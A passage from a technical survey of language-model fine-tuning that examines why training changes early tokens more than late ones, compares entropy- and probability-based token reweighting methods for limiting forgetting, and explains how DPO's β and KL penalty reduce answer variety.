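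The factor 1 − p also applies in DPO, to the tokens of both answers. It shrinks the gradient as training raises p for a token in the preferred answer, and enlarges it as training lowers p for a token in the rejected answer. If the rejected token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.5, the factor grows fifty-fold, and only the common factor for the whole pair limits the gradient's growth. Late tokens in rejected answers may therefore gain influence as DPO proceeds.

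### A theorem about predictable endings

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, develop the idea of predictable continuations into a theorem. They assume that once the base model has seen enough of an answer, it is almost certain of every token that follows. Formally, for any ε > 0 there is a position t\* after which

p(next token | prompt, answer so far) > 1 − ε

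The assumption applies to every refusal and every harmful answer in the training data. Any finite answer satisfies its condition if t\* is the last position, so the assumption is informative only when t\* comes early.

The proof starts from the fact that when one token has nearly all the probability, a small change in the scores hardly alters the probabilities. Lyu and colleagues take the matrix of derivatives of the probabilities with respect to the scores and show that the square root of the sum of its squared entries is below √(2ε). If the scores change with the parameters at a rate of at most C, the probabilities change at a rate below C·√(2ε). The gradients of SFT and DPO are both sums of such terms over the tokens, so each token after t\* contributes little.

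One update therefore leaves the late predictions almost as certain as before, and the same argument applies to the next update with a slightly larger ε. Lyu and colleagues conclude that training changes the model mainly before t\* and leaves the later predictions close to the base model's.

This conclusion holds only while the parameters' total movement stays below a limit, so it applies more to short training than to long training. The bound on the late tokens' combined gradient also grows with the number of late tokens. At ε = 0.01, the bound is about 0.14·C per late token, or about 43·C for 300 of them. A bound that large can't guarantee that the opening dominates, although the true gradient may be far smaller.

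The bigger problem is that the assumption holds only loosely in Lyu and colleagues' own measurements. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and measured how much probability the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to each actual next token. The average rose sharply after the first positions but then settled near 0.5 rather than 1. They call this a "soft" version of their assumption and point out that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many wordings would work.

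That is true, but with ε = 0.5 the factor √(2ε) equals 1, and the matrix it bounds has a size below 1 whatever the probabilities are, so the theorem places no useful limit on the late tokens. The simpler calculation gives a similar answer. If the average probability is 0.5, the target component also averages 0.5. No opening token can have a component above 1, so a typical late token's effect on its own score is at least half that of even the most surprising opening token. The difference between early and late tokens is therefore one of degree, and late tokens are far more numerous.

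Gradients that cancel out may explain why predictions late in a response still change so little. Among the training examples that reach the same context, let dₖ be the share in which token k comes next, and let pₖ be the probability the model gives it. The gradient for k's score is pₖ − 1 when k comes next and pₖ when it doesn't, so its average is pₖ − dₖ. Suppose the base model gives "request" and "question" a probability of 0.5 each, and the refusals use the two words equally often. Each example then produces a gradient of size 0.5 for each word, but half are positive and half are negative, so the average is zero. If instead the base model starts with "I cannot" 5% of the time and 95% of the examples do so, the average gradient is −0.9, and 95% of the examples raise the probability of that opening.

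By this reasoning, training changes the model's predictions where they disagree with the training data, even if the model is just as uncertain elsewhere. Averaging the sizes of individual gradients, as Qi and colleagues did, would not distinguish disagreement from uncertainty.

### Does distance weaken the signal?

Bach and colleagues accept that the changes concentrate at the start of a response but give a different reason. They argue that a late token depends on a longer context, so attention dilutes its gradient during backpropagation. They add that early tokens are part of the context for every later token, so the computations at an early position receive gradient from many terms of the loss, while those for the last token receive it only from that token's own term.

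The argument about dilution fits older recurrent networks better than transformers, the design of current language models. In a transformer, every position passes through the same number of layers, and attention connects it directly to any earlier position. The point about context holds for the model's internal states, but it doesn't imply that the model must learn less about late predictions, because all positions share the same parameters.

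Bach and colleagues define the size of the gradient at each position but instead report the KL divergence and the number of "base-favored tokens", which are vocabulary entries to which the base model gives a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. In harmful contexts, they counted about 45 of these tokens at the first positions and about 35 from position 15 onwards. For ordinary instructions, the counts were about 30 and 25. Most of the tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words.

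Bach and colleagues interpret these tokens as traces of unfinished learning. But probabilities add up to one, so raising one token's probability must lower another's, and that other token then counts as base-favoured. The counts were also highest at the start, where the models differed most. They therefore look more like a second measure of change than a sign of unfinished learning. Some of the differences may also come from the version change, since the comparison paired a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 chat model.

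The two explanations differ on how well the model should learn a token late in the response that it gave low probability. If predictability determines how much the model learns, it should learn the token readily. If distance weakens the signal, it should learn the token poorly even though the loss is high.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests with altered answers. Half the time, the answer began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful response and then switched abruptly to a refusal. A refusal at that point is very unlikely under any base model. The training greatly increased the KL divergence from the base model at later positions in harmful answers. They caution that KL divergence doesn't show whether a change makes behaviour safer or less safe, and they tested that separately.

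The result suggests that distance isn't a serious obstacle, since the model and the context length were the same as before. But it doesn't prove that predictability is the cause. The altered examples also trained the model on the middle of harmful answers, which training had rarely covered before, and that alone could explain the change. A cleaner test would compare tokens of equal probability at different positions. If a token with p = 0.3 had the same effect on the parameters at position 5 as at position 200, distance wouldn't matter.

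### Scattered changes in mathematical reasoning

A refusal involves one main decision at the start, while a solution to a maths problem involves many decisions that can come anywhere. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how reinforcement learning changes a model when the reward depends on a checkable answer instead of people's preferences. Their main base model was Qwen2.5-32B, which they compared with two trained versions. One was trained with DAPO, a form of GRPO without a KL penalty, and the other with SimpleRL, which constrains the model more tightly.

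The trained models generated 32 solutions to each problem from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Meng and colleagues then measured how much the base and trained models' predictions differed at each token. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergence of each model's distribution from the mean of the two distributions. It is symmetric and never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69.

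The two models made almost the same prediction at most positions. The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. These figures leave out the least likely tokens, which could hide small changes, but Meng and colleagues found the same pattern when they estimated the full distributions.

On average, the divergence was highest at the start, fell in the middle and rose a little at the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. But in individual solutions, large changes were scattered throughout. The average curve therefore doesn't imply that only the opening matters, even though it resembles the curve for refusals.

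Meng and colleagues tested how much the scattered changes matter by letting one model write a solution and having the other choose the token wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. They increased the number of these swaps until accuracy roughly matched the other model's. The table counts only swaps that changed the token.

| Main writer | Model supplying the swapped tokens | Tokens changed per solution | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
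|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew, so the gains don't depend on a single token. The trained models also rarely chose tokens that were unlikely under the base model. Where the divergence was high, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's first choices at these positions had a probability below 1% in the base model.

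These findings partly support the account based on predictability. The base model was already confident at most of the unchanged positions, and SimpleRL's large changes came mostly where the base model was unsure. But DAPO also overturned some confident predictions, which is unexpected if the gradients there are small. One possible reason is that when the model samples an unlikely token and the solution turns out right, that token has a gradient factor near 1.

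A comparison with SFT provides more direct evidence against distance as the explanation. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on 42,000 examples from a dataset of reasoning written by another model. The divergence was still highest near the start, but it was raised throughout the response, and far more tokens changed than under DAPO. Ordinary token training can therefore change late predictions in long answers when the examples differ from what the model would have written. The data and training method both differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

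If a few tokens matter so much, giving them more weight might be expected to help. Meng and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, multiplying each token's advantage by

w(t) = 1 + 0.3 · (σ(α · KL(t)) − ½)

where KL(t) estimates how much the latest updates have changed the prediction at that token. With a positive α, tokens that are changing quickly get up to 15% more weight. With a negative α, they get up to 15% less. The table gives the average accuracy on three sets of competition problems, over three runs each.

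| Weighting | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 42.5% ± 1.4 |
| More weight on fast-changing tokens | 45.1% ± 0.8 |
| Less weight on fast-changing tokens | 44.9% ± 0.1 |

Opposite weightings gave almost the same improvement, so the benefit can't come simply from concentrating on the tokens that change most. With three runs per setting, some of it may be luck. Meng and colleagues describe the experiment as exploratory and expect the best choice to depend on the model and the training method. They measured only accuracy in mathematics, so we don't know whether either weighting preserved more of the model's other abilities.

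### Abilities needed late in an answer

If a preference-trained model and its reference model make nearly the same predictions from the fiftieth token onwards, the trained model can still do whatever those predictions require, such as using correct grammar or recalling a fact that comes up in the text. If such an ability no longer shows in the trained model's own answers, preference training has probably suppressed it rather than erased it, by changing how the answers open so that they never reach the point where the model would use it.

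This inference holds only for the text on which researchers compared the models. *Shallow Preference Signals* compared them on answers that the DPO model had written. If DPO had trained the model to leave out historical background, few of these answers would contain dates, and the comparison would hardly test whether the model could still produce correct ones.

Agreement at most positions doesn't mean the answers are alike, either. In Meng and colleagues' experiment, the base model's accuracy tripled when SimpleRL changed 38 tokens per solution. Each model continues from the text so far, so a few different choices can lead to a different solution even if the two models agree everywhere else.

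An average can also hide the loss of a single-token fact. Suppose answers about a painkiller are 200 tokens long and one token gives the maximum dose. Training lowers the probability of the correct number from 0.9 to 0.1 and gives the rest to one wrong number. The KL divergence at that token is 0.8 · log 9, or about 1.76. If the dose comes at a different place in each answer, this adds less than 0.01 to the average at each position, which is too little to notice on a curve that levels off at 0.5.

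For the same reason, a curve of KL by position is a poor guide to the training weight at each position. The model's predictions at a fully weighted position can stay the same because they already fit the training data, and its predictions at a position with no weight can change because all positions share parameters. To test whether the model still predicts the correct dose, one would have to compare it before and after preference training on that token, with the same preceding text.

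## Can reweighting tokens keep general skills from being forgotten?

A token in the training data can have a low probability p because the model is unsure what comes next and spreads its probability over many tokens, or because it is almost certain of a different token. Plain SFT hardly distinguishes the two cases, because the gradient on the target token's score has size 1 − p in both. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* that most forgetting comes from tokens that contradict a confident prediction, and that training should give these tokens less weight.

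### Confident conflicts

The distinction depends on entropy, which measures how widely a prediction spreads over the vocabulary:

H = −Σ p(v) · ln p(v), summed over all tokens v

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and ln n when n tokens share it equally. Diao and colleagues call a training token a confident conflict if the model gives it a low probability and the entropy is low. In their example, a model that would confidently write "ball" has to learn "truncated icosahedron".

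In Diao and colleagues' data, high-entropy tokens were often words such as "depends" and "vary", where an argument can branch. The conflicts were mostly names such as "Jayden", rare technical terms and noise. Conflict tokens seldom appear in a model's own answers, because a token with a probability of 0.001 comes up about once in a thousand draws. Diao and colleagues give this as one reason why training on a model's own answers causes less forgetting.

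In a pilot experiment, they ran SFT but excluded from the loss every token that ranked in the bottom 15% for both entropy and probability. The drop on general benchmarks almost disappeared. They conclude that conflicts are the main cause of forgetting, but report no control run that excluded an equal number of other tokens.

### Entropy as a weight

Their full method, EAFT, replaces the mask with a gradual weight:

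w(t) = H₂₀(t) / ln 20

H₂₀ is the entropy over the 20 most likely tokens. It has a 0.999 correlation with the full entropy and takes almost no compute to calculate. The weight ranges from 0 to 1, and the program recalculates it throughout training as the model's predictions become more or less certain.

Suppose the model gives a wrong token a probability of 0.98 and spreads the other 0.02 evenly over 19 tokens, including the target. The gradient with respect to the token scores has a norm of about 1.40, and EAFT's weight is about 0.05. If the model is instead evenly unsure among 20 tokens, including the target, the norm is about 0.97 and the weight is 1. Plain SFT's gradient is therefore 1.4 times as large when the model is confidently wrong as when it is unsure. With EAFT's weighting, the gradient is 13 times as large when the model is unsure.

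Diao and colleagues attribute the damage to the very large gradients that conflicts produce, but the gradient norm can never exceed √2, so a conflict's gradient is only modestly larger than an uncertain token's. The bigger difference is that a conflict takes longer to correct. In the example, the wrong token's score is 6.8 above the target's, and training has to close that gap before the target becomes the more likely token, while in the uncertain case there is no gap to close.

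EAFT's weight doesn't depend on which token comes next, so it leaves the ideal solution unchanged. In the experiments, however, the model approached that solution very slowly on tokens where it was already confident. Plain SFT drove the loss on these low-entropy tokens towards zero, but under EAFT the loss stayed roughly constant throughout training.

### Results on three models

Diao and colleagues compared EAFT with three methods that use probability to set the weights:

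- Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), from Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, weights each token by its current probability p.
- Token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR) comes from Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its weight as exp(−loss/τ), which equals p^(1/τ), with a minimum of 0.01. Here τ is the median, over the answers in a batch, of each answer's average loss.
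- FLOW, from Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025), in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, weights whole examples instead of tokens. The weight is exp(−loss/median loss), calculated once from the model's losses before fine-tuning. An example with the median loss gets a weight of 0.37, and one with twice that loss gets 0.14.

They trained three instruction-tuned models on 19,000 maths problems with correct answers written by a much larger model. The general score averages MMLU, IFEval and CLUEWSC, a test of which noun a Chinese pronoun refers to. The maths score averages two years of the AIME competition and GSM8K, a set of school problems. Each cell gives the change in the general score, then the change in the maths score, in percentage points.

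| Method | Qwen3 4B | Qwen2.5 32B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | −4.6; +1.1 | −3.2; +22.7 | −6.0; +5.6 |
| SFT with a KL penalty | −1.5; +0.7 | −3.9; +9.8 | −6.1; +2.2 |
| FLOW | −2.0; +0.9 | −2.4; +21.6 | −5.2; +5.9 |
| DFT | −3.0; −4.8 | −4.1; +11.5 | −8.4; +1.9 |
| TALR | −4.9; −3.9 | −4.9; +15.7 | −5.1; +5.5 |
| EAFT | −1.0; +1.0 | −1.1; +21.7 | −3.9; +4.9 |

All three models lost the least general skill when trained with EAFT. The 32-billion-parameter model provides the best evidence, because it learned a great deal of maths under both plain SFT and EAFT, but lost two thirds less general skill under EAFT. The 4-billion-parameter model had little to learn from these data, so it is a weaker test of whether EAFT preserves old skills while teaching new ones.

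The same problem affects a test on software tool use. Plain SFT raised the tool-use score by 0.9 points and EAFT by only 0.3, so EAFT's smaller drop in general scores (3.6 points instead of 6.3) may partly reflect less learning. On medical questions, both methods gained roughly one point, and general scores fell by 1.6 points under EAFT and 4.8 under plain SFT.

The losses also varied by benchmark, which the averages don't show. Under plain SFT, Qwen3 4B lost 10.7 points on the Chinese pronoun test but less than one on MMLU. GLM4 lost 12.9 points on MMLU under plain SFT and still lost 9.4 under EAFT. Diao and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the best average over all the benchmarks, so the losses at the end of training may have been larger.

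Forgetting can be much worse than in the cases where EAFT was tested. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), SFT lowered general scores by 33.2 points on average across pairs of models. EAFT's results don't show how it would do in cases that severe.

Plain SFT might also do better with other settings. *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* reports that a smaller learning rate alone prevents much of the loss of general skills, with comparable results on the new task. Diao and colleagues used one learning rate for all the methods. EAFT is unlikely to act only as a smaller learning rate, because they trained with a version of Adam, which largely cancels any uniform shrinking of the gradients. But a comparison with plain SFT at a lower rate would show how much the token weights add.

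Outside language models, Sanyal and colleagues found a clearer trade-off between retaining old skills and learning new ones. They fine-tuned ResNet-18, an image classifier, on six smaller datasets. Ordinary training reduced its accuracy on the original data from 69.8% to 19.6%, while FLOW reduced it only to 65.2%. On the new data, FLOW reached 83.9% accuracy, compared with 89.1% for ordinary training.

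### Where probability and entropy disagree

The table below compares the weights for the two earlier cases and a third, in which the model gives the target a probability of 0.98.

| The model's prediction | DFT weight | EAFT weight |
|---|---|---|
| Sure of a wrong token | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Evenly unsure among 20 tokens | 0.05 | 1 |
| Sure of the target | 0.98 | 0.05 |

DFT gives both kinds of unlikely token a small weight, so it suppresses much of what the model could usefully learn along with the conflicts. EAFT suppresses only tokens where the model's prediction is already confident. The two methods also differ on tokens that the model already predicts correctly, but this matters less because the gradients for those tokens are already close to zero.

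Diao and colleagues warn that weighting by probability alone risks amplifying the harmful gradients from conflicts. The table shows the opposite for DFT, which gives a conflict a fiftieth of the weight EAFT does and also suppresses conflicts more strongly relative to uncertain tokens. If conflicts were the main cause of forgetting, DFT should have preserved general skills at least as well as EAFT. Instead, all three models lost more general skill with DFT than with EAFT, and two lost more than with plain SFT.

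One possible reason is that DFT changes which solution is optimal. The gradient of −log p is −(1/p) times the gradient of p. DFT multiplies this by p, which cancels the fraction, so it maximises the average probability of the training tokens instead of their average log-probability. Suppose 60% of the examples continue a sentence one way and 40% another. Plain SFT's loss is lowest when the model gives the two continuations probabilities of 60% and 40%, but DFT's is lowest when the model gives the more common one 100%. This sharpening could damage general skills even without conflicts.

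The comparison may also not be entirely fair. Diao and colleagues say TALR concentrates on hard tokens, but its formula gives them less weight, as *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) also explains. They say FLOW's weights follow the losses during training, but Sanyal and colleagues fix the weights beforehand. If the code matched these descriptions, the table does not show results for the published versions of TALR and FLOW.

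*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports its own comparison on three models that had not had general instruction tuning. The researchers trained a small set of added parameters on NuminaMath-CoT, a set of maths problems with worked solutions. Each cell gives the average maths score, followed by the average on three tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Qwen3 4B Base |
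|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.2; 25.7 | 10.0; 39.3 | 22.0; 43.9 |
| Plain SFT | 15.5; 31.2 | 21.9; 41.0 | 20.0; 48.2 |
| EAFT | 14.4; 32.2 | 22.7; 41.7 | 19.8; 48.4 |
| DFT | 32.8; 31.8 | 37.5; 41.0 | 34.7; 45.6 |
| TALR | 28.2; 31.6 | 35.8; 41.7 | 33.9; 46.2 |

EAFT again preserved slightly more general ability than plain SFT and improved maths about as much. DFT and TALR improved maths far more. Their general scores were no lower than plain SFT's for the two Qwen2.5 models, but two to three points lower for Qwen3 4B. Every general average ended above its starting value, probably because the training taught these models to answer in the expected form, so this experiment provides little evidence about forgetting.

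Models learned much more maths with DFT than with plain SFT here, but much less in Diao and colleagues' results. The two studies used different models and data. Diao and colleagues started with models that already followed instructions and trained them on answers from one strong model, so a low token probability may have meant something different in the two studies. Wu and colleagues also found large gains in maths from DFT, but they tested it on maths, code and visual reasoning and did not check whether the models lost other skills.

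Some methods combine the two signals. *PriFT* (2026) includes In-Distribution Fine-Tuning, which adjusts probability-based weights using a score that also depends on entropy.

### When the conflict is the lesson

A model with low entropy is confident but may be wrong. Suppose new guidelines lower the maximum dose of a painkiller, and the model still gives the old number a probability of 0.98. The developers most want to teach the new number, but EAFT cuts its weight to about 0.05. As the model becomes less certain of the old number, the weight rises only a little, to ln 2/ln 20, or 0.23, when the two numbers have a probability of 0.5 each.

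Diao and colleagues advise against using EAFT to correct outdated facts, and note that it also preserves the model's confident mistakes. DFT is even less suited to corrections, since its weight for the new number would start near 0.001. Safety training has the same problem whenever a model confidently predicts a compliant opening but has to learn to refuse.

In a further experiment, Diao and colleagues masked the 15% of tokens on which the model was most confident (those with the lowest entropy), whatever their probability. This prevented forgetting, but the model scored 65.6 in maths, compared with 69.3 under EAFT. They infer that conflicts carry information the model needs for the new task. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model had scored 68.3 before any training, and leaving out information would not by itself make it worse at maths.

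### Adding entropy instead

Wang, Gu and colleagues (February 2026) tested a different use of entropy in *Learning While Staying Curious*. SFT tends to make a model overconfident, and a common remedy is to subtract an entropy term, α · H, from the loss at each token, which rewards the model for staying uncertain. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 46,000 maths problems and applied this term either at every token or only at the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. The tests below cover science and general knowledge.

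| Method | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | ARC-Challenge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.2% | 32.4% | 63.2% | 40.6% |
| Plain SFT | 27.7% | 47.5% | 78.8% | 51.3% |
| Entropy term at every token | 28.0% | 45.9% | 77.2% | 50.4% |
| Entropy term at the top 20% | 29.6% | 47.9% | 79.3% | 52.3% |

Compared with plain SFT, adding the term to every token lowered two of the three scores, while adding it only to uncertain tokens raised all three slightly. These differences are small enough that they could partly be chance, and every version scored much higher than the model before training.

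Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the entropy term pulls every prediction towards equal probabilities across the whole vocabulary. Low-entropy tokens are often names and numbers, so the pull takes probability away from correct facts. It does little damage at a word like "alternatively", where several continuations make sense.

Their own method, CurioSFT, trains the model towards a flatter version of its own predictions that keeps the tokens in the same order. The amount of entropy it tries to add depends on how uncertain the prediction already is:

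0.5 · σ(2 · (H − 1.2))

A token with H = 0.1 gets a target increase of 0.05, and one with H = 2.5 gets 0.47. The method averaged 54.2% on the three tests, compared with 52.2% for a version that flattened all tokens with the same setting. DFT averaged 53.0% in the same experiments, which is better than plain SFT and adds to the mixed evidence on weighting by probability.

EAFT and CurioSFT intervene in different ways, but in both cases models kept more general ability when training left their confident predictions alone.

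### Token weights in DPO

All of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the same weights may help less in DPO, especially on a model's own answers. When the model has written both answers in a preference pair, they contain few confident conflicts, where the model strongly favours a different token from the one in the answer. DPO also reverses the update on rejected answers, so at a conflict it raises the probability of the token the model already favours.

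Se-DPO, the method of Zhao and colleagues, bases its weights on how much each token seems to matter for the preference. In DPO, each token's reward r(t) is β times its log-ratio. If these rewards are noisy estimates with variance v(t), the non-negative weights that give the least noisy total for a fixed amount of signal are

c(t) ∝ |r(t)| / v(t)

The program uses the reference model's entropy as a proxy for the variance, because rewards fluctuated more where the reference model was uncertain. A small network learns to map |r(t)| and entropy to a weight, and the program rescales the weights to average 1 in each answer. It also updates the weights throughout training. In one test, only about a third of the tokens in the top fifth by weight early in training were still in the top fifth at the end.

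The formula gives more weight to the tokens that EAFT protects. With equal rewards, a token at which the reference model had an entropy of 0.2 would get ten times the weight of one with an entropy of 2. The most weight would go to tokens where the reference model was sure and training has already moved the prediction far from the reference model's. If Diao and colleagues are right about SFT, and the same mechanism operates in DPO, these weights could increase forgetting.

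Zhao and colleagues did not test for forgetting. They used AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, in which a language model judges the quality of answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs labelled by one of their two reward models, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 50.6% with Se-DPO and 40.8% with DPO.

The MT-Bench scores nevertheless contain a warning. The model scored 7.9 out of 10 before preference training and 8.0 and 8.2 after DPO with the two sets of labels, but 7.4 and 6.9 after Se-DPO. For the run that scored 7.4, Zhao and colleagues list the results by category:

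| Category | Score after Se-DPO |
|---|---|
| Writing | 9.62 |
| Humanities | 9.57 |
| STEM | 9.47 |
| Roleplay | 9.40 |
| Extraction | 8.10 |
| Coding | 4.60 |
| Reasoning | 4.50 |
| Maths | 3.90 |

They don't list the starting model's category scores, but its average of 7.9 over eight categories means a total of about 63. Even with a perfect 10 in each of the first four categories, it must have scored about 23 in the other four (extraction, coding, reasoning and maths) combined. After Se-DPO, those four add up to 21.1, so their combined score fell by at least about two points, provided the same judge marked both models. This is thin evidence of forgetting, since each category has only ten questions, but it is the only evidence in these results. The smaller models, which Zhao and colleagues trained through a limited set of added parameters, showed no such drop.

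AttentionPO, the attention-weighted DPO of Huang and colleagues, uses the reference model as a judge to weight tokens. The model reads both answers and picks "A" or "B". Each token's weight is the attention it receives from that letter in the last layer, averaged over both orders of presentation. The program resets the first token's weight to the average, since models attend strongly to opening tokens regardless of content. Tokens such as "True", "No" and "doesn" often rank highest. The weights can be very uneven. On average, the top token in a preferred answer from Llama-3-8B-Instruct had 9% of the total weight, which is 33 times the average token's weight in an answer of typical length (357 tokens).

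Huang and colleagues used the same three benchmarks and left reasoning and knowledge questions to future work. Their method raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MT-Bench score from 6.78 to 7.19, while DPO left it at 6.73. That average shows no sign of damage, but the score in one category could still have dropped. The same starting model scored 7.9 in Zhao and colleagues' tests, so the two sets of MT-Bench scores are not comparable.

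The two groups also disagree about what a large weight does, although both put the weight in the same place in the DPO loss. Zhao and colleagues say it loosens the KL penalty on a token, while Huang and colleagues say it tightens the penalty. The algebra supports Huang and colleagues. If each token has its own penalty strength β(t), the reward is β(t) times the log-ratio, so the weight in the loss should be β(t)/β. Zhao and colleagues define the weight as the inverse, β/β(t), and so interpret a large weight as a weak penalty.

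Even so, a larger weight produces a larger gradient, which may shift the model's predictions more at that token than at its neighbours. Measuring the KL divergence separately at heavily and lightly weighted tokens would show which effect is stronger.

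## Does preference training predictably make a language model's answers less varied?

The KL penalty might seem to protect the variety of a model's answers. But when β is small, even the optimum under the penalty can put nearly all the probability on one answer, as in the example of photographs and cartoons. At that optimum, the odds between two answers are

p\*(y₁)/p\*(y₂) = q(y₁)/q(y₂) · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

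Suppose the reference model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, and 60% of people prefer the first. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that preference corresponds to a reward gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. With β = 0.1, this gap multiplies the reference odds of 1.5 by 1.5¹⁰, which gives new odds of 1.5¹¹, or about 86 to 1. The fine-tuned model gives the first answer 98.9% of the time, although the reference model already matched people's preferences exactly.

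| β | Odds for the first answer | Probability of the first answer | Chance that 16 samples include the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.5 | 60% | 99.97% |
| 1 | 2.25 | 69% | 99.7% |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 77% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 86 | 98.9% | 17% |
| 0.05 | 4,988 | 99.98% | 0.3% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general rule that training raises the odds of the majority's choice to the power 1/β. They say β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1. If 80% of people prefer one of two answers that the model was equally likely to give before training, the trained model gives the preferred answer 99.9999% of the time at β = 0.1.

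They also expect the model to settle on one of two synonyms when people hardly care which it uses, but whether it does depends on β. A preference of 52% to 48% becomes 69% to 31% at β = 0.1, and the second word practically disappears only at β = 0.01.

Lowering β can also increase variety. If 60% of people preferred the second answer instead, β = 1 would make the two answers equally likely, which is more varied than the reference model, while β = 0.1 would give the second answer a probability of 97.5%. Predicting the change in variety from β therefore also requires knowing which answers the reward favours and how common they already are.

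### When several answers are equally good

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) applies the same odds formula to tasks with several correct answers. If two answers have the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and their odds stay the same at any β. A reward for mathematics usually gives every correct solution one point, so the optimum doesn't change how common a rare correct method is relative to the usual one.

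Real training can do worse than this. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both equally. With ordinary training, all but one run ended up writing a single number. Most of these settled on 1, which the model had favoured from the start. When two answers are equally rewarded, the optimum can't favour the one that was rarer before training, so any run that settled on 2 had missed it. Chance probably plays a part, since a batch that happens to contain more 2s pushes the model towards 2, and a weak penalty does little to pull it back.

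Their remedy gives good answers that are rare under the reference model a reward bonus just large enough to make all good answers equally likely at the optimum. With this bonus, many runs produced both numbers about equally often.

The effect was smaller when a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model answered open-ended requests. Ordinary GRPO lowered the average embedding distance between answers from 0.220 to 0.193 and the number of distinct answers per prompt from 4.01 to 3.96. The optimum may be extreme, but training moved this model only slightly towards it. The remedy raised the number of distinct answers to 4.14 or 4.62, depending on the form of the KL penalty, but did not restore the embedding distance.

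### Is the KL penalty to blame?

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same formula. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents it as proof that a KL penalty prevents collapse, since every answer the reference model can give keeps a probability above zero. The probability does stay above zero, but this offers little protection because it can be very small. At β = 0.05, the second answer in the example appears about once in 5,000 samples.

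*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising average reward and argues that the KL penalty only counteracts it. An older paper, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, also traced the collapse to standard reinforcement learning. The table is consistent with both papers, since a stronger penalty brings the model back towards the reference model's 60%.

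Slocum and colleagues blame the penalty itself, because it combines two terms:

KL(p ‖ q) = H(p, q) − H(p)

H(p) is the entropy of the model's answers, so subtracting it from the penalty rewards variety. The cross-entropy, H(p, q), penalises text to which the reference model assigns low probability. A single coefficient, β, sets the strength of both terms, so developers who want more variety have to raise β, which also ties the model more closely to the reference model.

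Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy its own weight, α:

maximise the average of r(x, y), plus α · H(p), minus β · H(p, q)

Setting α = β gives the standard objective. At other values, the optimum raises all the standard odds to the power β/α. With β = 0.1 in the example, α = 0.2 reduces odds of 86 to 1 to 9.3 to 1, so the first answer's probability falls from 98.9% to 90%. At α = 1 it falls to 61%, close to the share of people who prefer that answer.

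The method also weakens the reference model's influence. Suppose a garbled answer is 1,000 times less probable than a fluent one under the reference model. At α = 1 and β = 0.1, the reference term makes the garbled answer only about half as probable as the fluent one (1,000^0.1 ≈ 2), and any further reduction has to come from the reward. This may be one reason Slocum and colleagues found that quality declined when α was large. Another reason they suggest is that some disagreement among raters is error, which favouring the majority filters out.

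To test Soft Preference Learning, Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on a dataset of human preferences and generated 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. The usual way to get more varied answers is to raise the sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities at every token and soon produces nonsense. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between variety and quality than DPO with a higher temperature in all nine pairings of three variety measures with three quality measures. In six of the nine, it also beat every sampling method they tried.

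The extra variety helped with hard problems. On the hardest grade-school maths questions, with 128 attempts per question, Soft Preference Learning beat standard DPO by 10% and DPO with a higher temperature by 4%. On easy and medium questions, standard DPO did best. Because the researchers changed the objective and variety changed as predicted, these experiments support the theory more directly than comparisons between released models can.

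### A weaker penalty at one token

Methods such as Se-DPO let β vary by token position, so they should sharpen some choices more than others. Suppose the two answers in the example begin with different words and are predictable after that. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.05 at the first word reduces the second answer's share from 1.1% to 0.02%, and raising it to 0.5 increases the share to 23%. Making the same changes at a later position where only one word makes sense would have almost no effect on variety.

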